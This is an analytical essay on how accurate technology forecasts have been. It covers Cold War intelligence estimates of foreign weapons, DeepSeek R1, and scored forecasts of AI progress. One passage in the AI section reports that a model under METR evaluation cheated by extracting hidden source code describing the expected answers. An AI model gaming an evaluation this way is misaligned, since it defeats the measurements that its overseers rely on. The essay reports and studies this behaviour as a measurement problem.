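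That conclusion would go too far, because a forecast is foreign only when the forecaster's country differs from the country the forecast is about. Suppose American and Japanese forecasters are each right 50% of the time about their own country and 30% of the time about the other. If each group makes as many forecasts about one country as about the other, both groups are right 40% of the time, and so are the forecasts about each country. Neither the forecaster's country nor the country forecast would show any effect on accuracy, although foreign forecasts were much worse. The researchers would have had to test the combination of the two, and New Space Economy does not list that combination. The forecasts also came from public documents, so they are weak evidence about programmes that a government is trying to hide.

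The Mullins report found that forecasts were generally better than uninformed guesses, and that six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess by a statistically significant margin. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds these comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. But the follow-up treated every forecast as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. Open Philanthropy says this led to odd verdicts and advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

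For one of the collected forecasts, this choice decides whether it counts as correct. In 1972, someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong about the level in 2000, but its date was only five years off over a 28-year horizon, well within a 30% margin.

### Confidence and benchmarks

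Few of these forecasts came with probabilities, though Kahn and Wiener came close. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue for "a great likelihood" of each of their 100 innovations by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to happen. He supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That range corresponds to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they should have given everything on the main list more than 83%.

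Only about 45% of the main list came true. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation 90%, their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.55 + (0.90 − 0.45)² = 0.45

which is far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" means something like 65–90%. Even at 65% the score would be 0.29. Kahn and Wiener did deny that they were trying to predict the future, and Albright's strict rule made failures more likely. But the share of hits would have to double to reach 90%, so they were almost certainly overconfident if they meant the list as a set of forecasts.

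The same reasoning does not work for Kott and Perconti's statements, because their hit rate of 76% is compatible with either overconfidence or underconfidence. If "will" means a 95% chance, about four of the 81 statements should have failed. Fifteen scored below one half, which looks overconfident. But Kott and Perconti often added the "will" themselves when they removed the caveats, and O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainty at length. If the forecasters had a 60% chance in mind, about 49 statements should have come true. At least 59 did, which would make the forecasters underconfident.

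It is also hard to know whether 76% is good. Kott and Perconti compare it with a 30-year study of mental health care, whose forecasts were right in 13 of 18 cases, or 72%. Forecasters in that study expected nine developments to happen and nine not to, so coin tosses would have got about half right, with only about a 5% chance of getting 13 or more. But nearly all the statements in Kott and Perconti's study are predictions that something will happen, and only five are predictions that something will not happen or will not change. Someone with no knowledge of weapons who answered "yes, it will exist" every time would have scored between about 70% and 82%, depending on how the judges marked those five.

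That comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, whose skill went into choosing the technologies. Measuring that skill would have required a longer list from the 1990s that included ideas the forecasters had considered and rejected. Some of their choices were also easy. O'Hanlon wrote in his 2000 book that satellites and radar aircraft such as the US JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Open Philanthropy suggests two simple benchmarks for future studies, a poll of well-educated people at the time of the forecast and a straight extension of the existing trend. The 25-year nuclear forecasts of 1988 and 1997 are much more informative because they gave numerical probabilities, which researchers could compare with simple rules.

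A forecast of a country's own technology can also become more likely to come true if it wins funding for that technology. STAR21 fed into the Army's main plan for science and technology, and the scientists who judged it told Lyons and colleagues that such studies help them justify their budgets. American forecasts of what Russia or China will develop don't have this effect, so accuracy in forecasting American technology may not extend to foreign technology.

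Finally, Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any technologically developed country had it. They did this deliberately, to separate technical progress from politics, but an intelligence agency has to say which country. Suppose ten countries each have a 13% chance of building a certain weapon by 2020, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them builds it is

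1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

An expert could therefore be right to give the weapon a 75% chance of existing somewhere, while the chance that a particular rival has it is only 13%. In reality, the countries' chances would not be independent, because countries copy each other and run into the same technical problems. The chances would also be unequal. The rival that worries an intelligence agency is usually one of the more capable countries, so its chance would be higher than 13%, but how much higher can't be worked out from the 75%.

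## How often technological surprises were foreseen

Historians of technological surprise start with an event that shocked people and look for what specialists had said beforehand, rather than scoring old lists of forecasts. They often find that specialists had predicted a good deal of it, because some parts of a forecast of foreign technology can be right when others are wrong.

Specialists outside a country may foresee a technological surprise in four separate respects. They may know of the programme, forecast that it will produce the capability, give dates that include the event, or foresee how the public and politicians will react.

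### The first Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. US analysts had known for years that it was working on one. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, later part of the CIA, expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the office's forecasts then became more precise and less accurate. In December 1947 the office thought it "almost certain" that the Soviet Union could not produce a bomb before 1951. By July 1948 the CIA was telling the president that a bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but the most probable date was mid-1953 (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

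A committee of several agencies kept both dates in its estimate of 1 July 1949. In a cover note, the State Department said that reliable intelligence now supported, for the first time, what had been educated guesses. It added that the estimate assumed the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners wanted to be safe. The Soviet test came eight weeks later. The agencies had become more confident in their forecast, yet it was much too late even though they had deliberately made it a little early. According to Burr's (2009) edited collection of documents about the test, the CIA repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion and three days before President Truman announced it.

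Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the error was only "a few months", and a senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was measuring from the earliest possible date, which the Soviet Union had beaten by about ten months; it had beaten the most probable date by nearly four years. The smaller error is arguably more serious, because analysts should expect to miss their most probable date quite often, but an earliest possible date is supposed to be a limit. An earlier report, from June 1947, had called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit", assuming that Soviet scientists would work as fast as the Americans had.

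Relying on prewar geological surveys, the analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use except in making uranium metal, and Steury writes that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the ore reserves could not support such a programme and did not change their forecast dates. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

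Fifteen years later US analysts made a very similar mistake about China. They had followed its nuclear programme for years, and in CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) they had concluded that it was more ambitious than they had thought. In August 1964 new photographs convinced them that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was for nuclear tests and could be ready in about two months. But CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded that "on balance" the test would not come until after the end of the year. China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate.

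The drafters had again based their estimate on the supply of nuclear material. The only Chinese production reactor they had found had probably started in early 1964, and they thought it would take at least 18 months from startup to produce enough plutonium and build a device. Even if the reactor had started in late 1963, a device would be ready in mid-1965 at the earliest. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without having a device nearly ready, but explained this by the uneven progress of other Chinese projects. The bomb used uranium-235, so the time needed to produce plutonium did not determine when it would be ready.

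In both cases, analysts added up the sources of material they knew about and trusted the total over more direct signs of progress. Such calculations tend to give dates that are too late, because any mine or plant the analysts missed can only make the true date earlier. In 1964 the agencies had photographed only about half of the places with terrain suitable for a reactor.

The August estimate on China expressed doubt much better than the Soviet one. It said that the evidence did not permit "a very confident estimate" and that a test might come before the end of the year. A reader could have taken this as a warning that the judgment might soon change. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), a CIA memorandum, withdrew the judgment on 15 October, the day before the explosion. It said that a test could occur at any time and would in any case occur within six to eight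 months. The agencies were therefore right about the date only if the October memorandum is counted instead of the August estimate.

Senior officials already expected China's nuclear test before the intelligence estimate of its date was corrected. On 17 September, McCone (1964) recorded in *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not much care about the exact date, because he considered the test inevitable and knew of nothing he would do differently if he knew it. *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964) reports that on 29 September he told the public that the test might happen "in the near future" and that one explosion did not amount to a stockpile. His warning probably did more to prepare Americans than a correct date in a secret estimate would have.

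### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Newspapers and members of Congress accused the CIA of having missed it. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, argue from declassified documents that the US government had known a satellite launch was coming. The Soviet Union had announced in 1955 that it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. In a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of December 1955, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union "could" orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In another NIE in March 1957, they judged that it was capable of doing so that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

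These forecasts concerned what the Soviet Union could do, which is safer to forecast than what it will do. In January 1956, the CIA's scientific office judged that a satellite launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow spared no cost or effort. No launch took place in that period, but that did not prove the judgment wrong. An internal CIA review in 1958 said that the agency had been "very proud" when the Soviet launch seemed to prove its estimate, although it "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

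The CIA's later accounts sometimes give it more credit for foresight. A web page on the agency's Sputnik documents says that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was "imminent". But Ryan and Keeley recount that on 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to the Pentagon that his people did not think the evidence was good enough for "a probability statement" about when the launch would happen. At the end of September, a CIA report from a scientific conference gave the impression that the satellite was not yet ready, but it was launched on the last day of that conference.

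Officials had also predicted the public reaction to Sputnik, which is often described as the real surprise. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, then a senior CIA official, urged that the United States launch a satellite first to gain the prestige. The National Security Council's May 1955 policy paper said that the first country to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, one of President Eisenhower's advisers, called it a race that the country must not lose.

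Eisenhower approved the policy paper but did not accept that speed mattered. His administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which offered better science and kept the satellite separate from military missiles, although the Army's proposal could have been ready a year earlier. He already had the forecast and disagreed with his advisers about how much the reaction would harm him, so better forecasting would not have changed the decision.

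Ryan and Keeley wrote for the journal of the CIA, which has an obvious interest in finding that it succeeded. Their evidence that the agency gave warnings is still strong, because the estimates and memoranda date from before the launch, but it is weaker on whether those warnings were persuasive. Herbert Scoville, who had helped to lead the scientific office, said in 1961 that the office had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had few hard facts to support the guess.

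### India in 1974 and 1998

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. US agencies knew that it had the plutonium and skill to do so, and in August 1972 they had estimated a roughly even chance of a test within several years. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects many other forecasts. State Department analysts warned in January 1972 that India might well succeed in hiding its preparations, because US intelligence was giving the matter only modest priority. In March the head of Canada's atomic energy agency saw "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi and her chief nuclear official remained in office. In June a Japanese diplomat said that India had decided to test, and he named the right desert. The State Department discounted his view because it was not his government's official position. Five months before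 the explosion, the US embassy in New Delhi reported that an early test was less likely than in previous years.

So for nearly every question, someone had the right answer, but officials at the time had no good way of knowing whom to believe. The sources who sounded most certain were wrong. Around the start of 1972, several secret reports that seemed credible and consistent with each other said that a test was imminent, in some cases that month. When nothing happened, interest declined, and analysts wrote less about the subject in the 20 months before the explosion.

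The official post-mortem, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), blamed this lack of urgency and the habit of studying India's capabilities more than its intentions. The agencies had asked for satellite photographs that might have shown the preparations, but nobody asked the photographic centre to examine them. That failure is much harder to excuse than the "waffling" for which the post-mortem also criticised the 1972 estimate. The post-mortem said that the estimate's own evidence supported odds of 60–40 in favour of a test. Raising the forecast from 50% to 60% would have lowered its squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, but the criticism is weak because one explosion cannot show which number was better, and the reviewers already knew that India had tested.

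The 1972 estimate was more accurate about the reaction to a test. It predicted that a test would be extremely popular in India and would annoy foreign governments. State Department analysts had added that a test would put foreign nuclear aid at risk, and Canada did stop supplying reactor fuel and equipment afterwards.

India next tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and again the United States had no warning. George Tenet, the CIA's director, said of the forecast that "we did not get it right". The programme was no secret by then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, experts had known since 1974 that India could explode a device at any time. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just taken office, had promised in its election platform to exercise the option of nuclear weapons.

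A review by Admiral David Jeremiah, whose press briefing the CIA (1998) published, found that officials had expected the BJP to behave like a Western party that drops a costly promise once it is in power. They foresaw that a test would bring economic penalties and could not see why India would accept them, which helped mislead them about the test. India had also learned to hide its work. In 1995 US intelligence detected preparations for a test, and Washington persuaded India to stop, probably preventing it. But the evidence that US officials used gave India some idea of what satellites could see, which made the next warning harder.

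Jeremiah's team of ten analysts needed about five days to piece together signs that something might have been going on. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, one analyst had regularly covered the problem, and had to separate those signs from years of similar activity at the same site without knowing which days mattered. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistan's claim to have warned of the tests, he replied that Pakistan had been doing so "since about 1974". A warning repeated for 24 years was likely to come true eventually, but it gave little indication of whether a test would happen in the next month.

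### A fighter, a glide vehicle and a language model

In July 2009 Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, said in a speech in Chicago that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. Fifth-generation fighters are the newest type, designed to be hard to detect by radar. On 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, China flew the J-20, a large stealthy fighter, for the first time. The flight did not refute his forecast, although many accounts treat it that way, because Gates was talking about fleets, and a prototype can fly many years before a fighter enters service. But just before the visit he acknowledged that China might be somewhat further ahead with the aircraft than US intelligence had predicted.

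The forecast later proved wrong. China's defence ministry said in September 2017 that the J-20 was in service, and by 2025 outside estimates put the fleet in the hundreds. Other forecasts from the same period were much more accurate. In November 2009 a deputy commander of China's air force said on television that a new fighter would fly soon and enter service in eight to ten years, or 2017–19. A US Air Force intelligence analyst told a congressional commission in 2010 that he expected it to enter service around 2018. Gates had given his figures while defending a decision to stop buying the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, so his audience had reason to treat them with caution.

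On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world. Such a vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to its target. The Pentagon later said the vehicle had travelled about 40,000 kilometres and come close to its target. The Financial Times reported in October that the test had taken US intelligence by surprise. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, said it was very close to a "Sputnik moment".

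The United States had known for years that China was working on glide vehicles. China had shown one for a shorter-range missile, the DF-17, at a parade in 2019, and in February 2020 the general in charge of defending North America told Congress that China was testing one with intercontinental range. The Soviet Union had already deployed a system in the 1960s that could send a warhead part of the way round the earth in orbit. Combining the two was new, but US estimates from before the test remain secret, so outsiders cannot say whether analysts had forecast it or given a date.

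The third Chinese case is R1, a language model that works through problems step by step before it answers. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, which the American company OpenAI had first offered in preview four months earlier. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips for most such models, fell by 17% in one day, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value.

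Specialists were already watching DeepSeek. Its prices had forced Chinese competitors to cut theirs in May 2024, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had argued that Chinese-made models would become important, as Chinese electric cars and drones had. In November 2024 DeepSeek previewed R1 and promised to release an open version. In December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. This figure caused much of the alarm in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek published it.

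US officials had been more confident of their country's lead. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was "a couple years ahead" of China in AI and would not let it catch up. In step-by-step reasoning alone, DeepSeek's R1 came much sooner than her remark suggested, although she was not forecasting a date for that particular model. Predicting the fall in Nvidia's shares would have required anticipating how investors would react, which even someone who had read every DeepSeek paper could not have learned from the papers alone.

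The table gives the answers for the eight events. Where officials and specialists disagreed, it relies mainly on what governments said.

| Event | Programme known? | Capability forecast? | Date within the forecast? | Reaction foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 | yes | yes, for the early 1950s | no, ten months before the earliest date | not in the estimates |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | yes | yes | yes for the capability; no forecast of a launch date | yes, but the president discounted it |
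| Chinese atomic bomb, October 1964 | yes | yes | no in August; yes the day before | partly |
| Indian test, May 1974 | yes | yes | even odds over several years | yes, in outline |
| Indian tests, May 1998 | yes | yes | no, officials expected none soon | partly |
| J-20, first flight 2011, in service by 2017 | yes | yes | no for Gates's date of service; yes for two others | no clear forecast |
| Chinese glide vehicle in orbit, July 2021 | yes | partly | no public date | no clear forecast |
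| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | yes | partly | sooner than officials implied | apparently not |

Specialists knew about the programme in all eight cases and had clearly forecast the capability in six. Only Sputnik arrived when the main official forecasts had said it could. The last column is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. Officials foresaw much of the reaction in the Indian cases and Sputnik, but in most of the others they do not seem to have tried to predict it.

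### Breakthroughs that did not come

All eight events happened, but governments and commentators have also feared many technologies that never arrived. Any judgment of how good the warnings were should include those fears too.

In December 1958 Aviation Week reported as fact that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, which would have been able to stay in the air for days. President Eisenhower said publicly that there was no reliable evidence for it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union did fly an ordinary bomber with a small reactor on board to study shielding, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. Supporters of the United States' own nuclear aircraft programme used the report to argue for more money. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion, because a useful aircraft still seemed remote.

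In 1977 the same magazine published claims that the Soviet Union was close to a particle-beam weapon, which would destroy missile warheads with a stream of fast charged particles. The most prominent source was George Keegan, a general who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence. He was very sure of the claim and pointed to a mysterious site near the Soviet nuclear test range at Semipalatinsk. Harold Brown, the defense secretary and a physicist, doubted it. After the Cold War, visitors learned the site had been used to test nuclear rocket engines. In the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* more carefully said the Soviet Union might be able to test a prototype against satellite electronics in the 1990s, but the country broke up before anyone could check.

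The third case was a feared civilian breakthrough. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate computing. The US and British governments started large research programmes, partly in response. Japanese researchers did build fast parallel machines, but by 1992 these were far short of the original goals, and ordinary commercial computers had overtaken them. The book's warning is hard to score because it was mostly about what Japan could achieve, but readers who acted on it were preparing for something that did not happen.

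These three predictions came from a magazine, a retired general and two authors, not from NIEs, and the government publicly disagreed with the first two. They are therefore evidence against alarmed predictions in general more than against intelligence agencies. The agencies also raised many false alarms, such as the missile gap and the many friendly countries they wrongly expected to seek nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

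A warning system can work well even if it produces many false alarms. Burr recounts that the US network for detecting nuclear explosions picked up the first Soviet test in its 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. On that record, a new alert had less than a 1% chance of being a bomb. The network was still a great success, because checking an alert took little effort and missing a bomb could have done serious harm. If each alert had led to a new weapons programme, the same rate of false alarms would have been ruinous.

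### Why famous surprises give no rate of failure

The main forecasts got the date right in one case out of eight. This is a poor guide to how often governments should expect to be wrong, because the eight cases are famous for having surprised people. An event that arrived on schedule had little chance of getting on the list.

Suppose an agency follows 200 foreign projects and correctly gives each a 10% chance of success within ten years. About 20 succeed, so the agency is well calibrated. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that the agency thought every one of them unlikely. The agency's Brier score will be 0.81 on those 20 projects, which is very poor, but 0.09 over all 200. Even if the historian describes each case accurately, the study could persuade the government to replace a good agency.

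A list of famous false alarms has the same defect in reverse. If the agency gives another 50 projects a 90% chance of success and five fail, someone can write a book about those five and accuse the agency of exaggeration. Even together, the two books leave out the 45 expected successes and the 180 projects that rightly caused no alarm, and readers cannot work out how many of these there were.

Selection also distorts the apparent direction of timing errors. People ask what went wrong when a weapon appears earlier than forecast, but there is usually no particular day when a late weapon prompts the same question. The CIA's audit of 17 Soviet weapons found that only one came early and that analysts had usually overestimated Soviet progress on the weapons it covered. A history of surprises would probably include only the early one, leading readers to conclude that analysts underestimate foreign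 technology.

To find a rate, a researcher has to choose the forecasts without regard to their outcomes. Miller did this for US nuclear estimates, and Tetlock and colleagues did it for their long-range nuclear forecasts. No one has done this for a broad list of feared foreign breakthroughs. Such a list would need to include obscure warnings as well as famous ones, and record how firmly each person gave their warning.

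### What survives the selection

The most reliable pattern in the table is that specialists usually know a programme exists. The eight events were chosen because they surprised people, which should produce too many wrong dates and partly explains the poor record on timing. It should also produce too many programmes that nobody knew about, since those make the most dramatic surprises, yet specialists knew about all eight.

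Evidence that a surprise was foreseen needs some discounting, because people who look back search hard for warnings and will nearly always find one among thousands of reports. Knowing of a programme is also a low standard when the government concerned has announced it, as Moscow had with its satellite and the BJP had with its weapons policy. Some surprises were not foreseen. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq found a far larger effort to enrich uranium than Western intelligence had known about, and US and British analysts had missed Argentina's enrichment plant. Both countries were already under suspicion, so the surprise was more about the scale and methods of their secret work than about their interest in nuclear technology.

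Analysts are therefore probably better at detecting that a programme exists than at predicting when it will succeed, at least for large programmes. A programme leaves traces for years in buildings, purchases, publications and people, so analysts have many chances to notice one. The date depends on technical problems that the rival's own engineers may not yet have solved, and often on a late political decision. India could have tested a device long before 1998, and only a small group of people knew when it would. It should be easier to estimate when a rival will be able to do something than when it will choose to, but the Soviet case shows that analysts can be years out on capability as well.

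There is too little evidence about forecasts of reactions to make a comparison. Intelligence agencies study foreign countries, but the reaction that matters most to a government is often the one at home. The CIA made an unusual and good forecast of how Sputnik would affect American prestige.

Specialists also knew about the programmes behind false alarms. The Soviet Union really was studying nuclear aircraft and particle beams, and Japan had published its plans for the Fifth Generation computer project. If specialists know about nearly all programmes, whether they succeed or fail, the fact that a programme exists does little to show whether it will succeed. Without further evidence, an analyst who has found every programme still has only the base rate of success to go on.

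## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Several groups have put fixed lists of questions about AI to forecasters in advance and then waited for the answers, so nobody chose the questions by how they turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores part of a tournament that the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in the subjects, answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had known outcomes when the institute scored them. (Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist.)

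AI progressed much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. The first three rows are benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
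| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These numbers are very low, but they do not prove overconfidence. If each one is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a calibrated group's numbers would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many questions. For four independent questions, the chance that such a group's numbers add up to s or less is s⁴/24, as long as s is no more than 1. The experts' four numbers add up to 0.985, and a calibrated group would have about a 4% chance of a total that low. The superforecasters' numbers add up to 0.389, for which the chance is about 0.1%.

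However, the four results were not independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single event, the experts gave it a chance of about 25%, so its occurrence is unremarkable. The superforecasters gave it just under 10%, which would put it slightly outside an 80% range. Both groups clearly underestimated progress, but the evidence that they were overconfident is much weaker, especially for the experts.

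The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times too high. Their mistake about AI therefore did not come from a general reluctance to expect technical change.

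Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

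### An expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score by any AI system on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. The 2026 forecast is already too low, because the institute will count the best score on any set.

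The size of this error is less certain. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, though together they had solved three different problems. A forecast of 14% is about two problems, so the median expert was off by about three. The post gives no range for the 2026 forecast, so there is no way to tell whether the experts were overconfident or had allowed for a result like this.

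The panel's next test used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Length here means human time, so a model with an 80% horizon of three hours may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

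The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left. (Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the result.)

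The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, early April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5. The experts' median forecast for the horizon will probably prove too low, but the question does not close until the end of 2026.

A forecast of AI progress may also be hard to settle. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes gives a longer time horizon than counting them as failures. By November the problem had become general enough that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included it in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities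 are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How often the ranges held the result

The best evidence on overconfidence comes from the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. The survey's 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about 110 to 150 did so for each question.

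| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
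| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

A good median and a good range are different achievements. On FrontierMath the median was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed. On OSWorld the median was more than 12 points too low, but over 85% of the ranges held the result, because people knew they were unsure and gave wide ones. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so its figure for the ranges may refer to the earlier number.)

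Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the actual result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public opinion. By contrast, Kelly and Mandel found that Canadian analysts gave much too narrow ranges when tested on city populations.

This is a good result, but it comes from one year and only seven outcomes, so the 906 ranges are much weaker evidence than they seem. Fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Some forecasters were careless, since they predicted RE-Bench scores above the highest that its tasks seem to allow, about 1.8.

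Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though three events are far too few to judge the forecasters by.

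Individual experts' ranges can be too narrow even when the panel's forecasts as a whole are spread widely enough. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the institute's panel came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the combined forecasts form a well-calibrated bell curve and half of its variance comes from disagreement, a typical expert's own curve is only 71% as wide, and the experts' curves have different centres. Their individual 80% ranges would then contain the outcome only about 54% of the time. A government that consults one adviser would therefore tend to underestimate the uncertainty, even if the panel as a whole was well calibrated.

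### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events. Their assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

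In this grading, a pace of 50% means progress was half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which works out to a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

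The overall figure depends on how the authors weighted these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors averaged the categories instead, because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of what AI can do, and got a lower figure of 58–66%. The grade for METR's time horizon also depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph the authors originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central version of their model.

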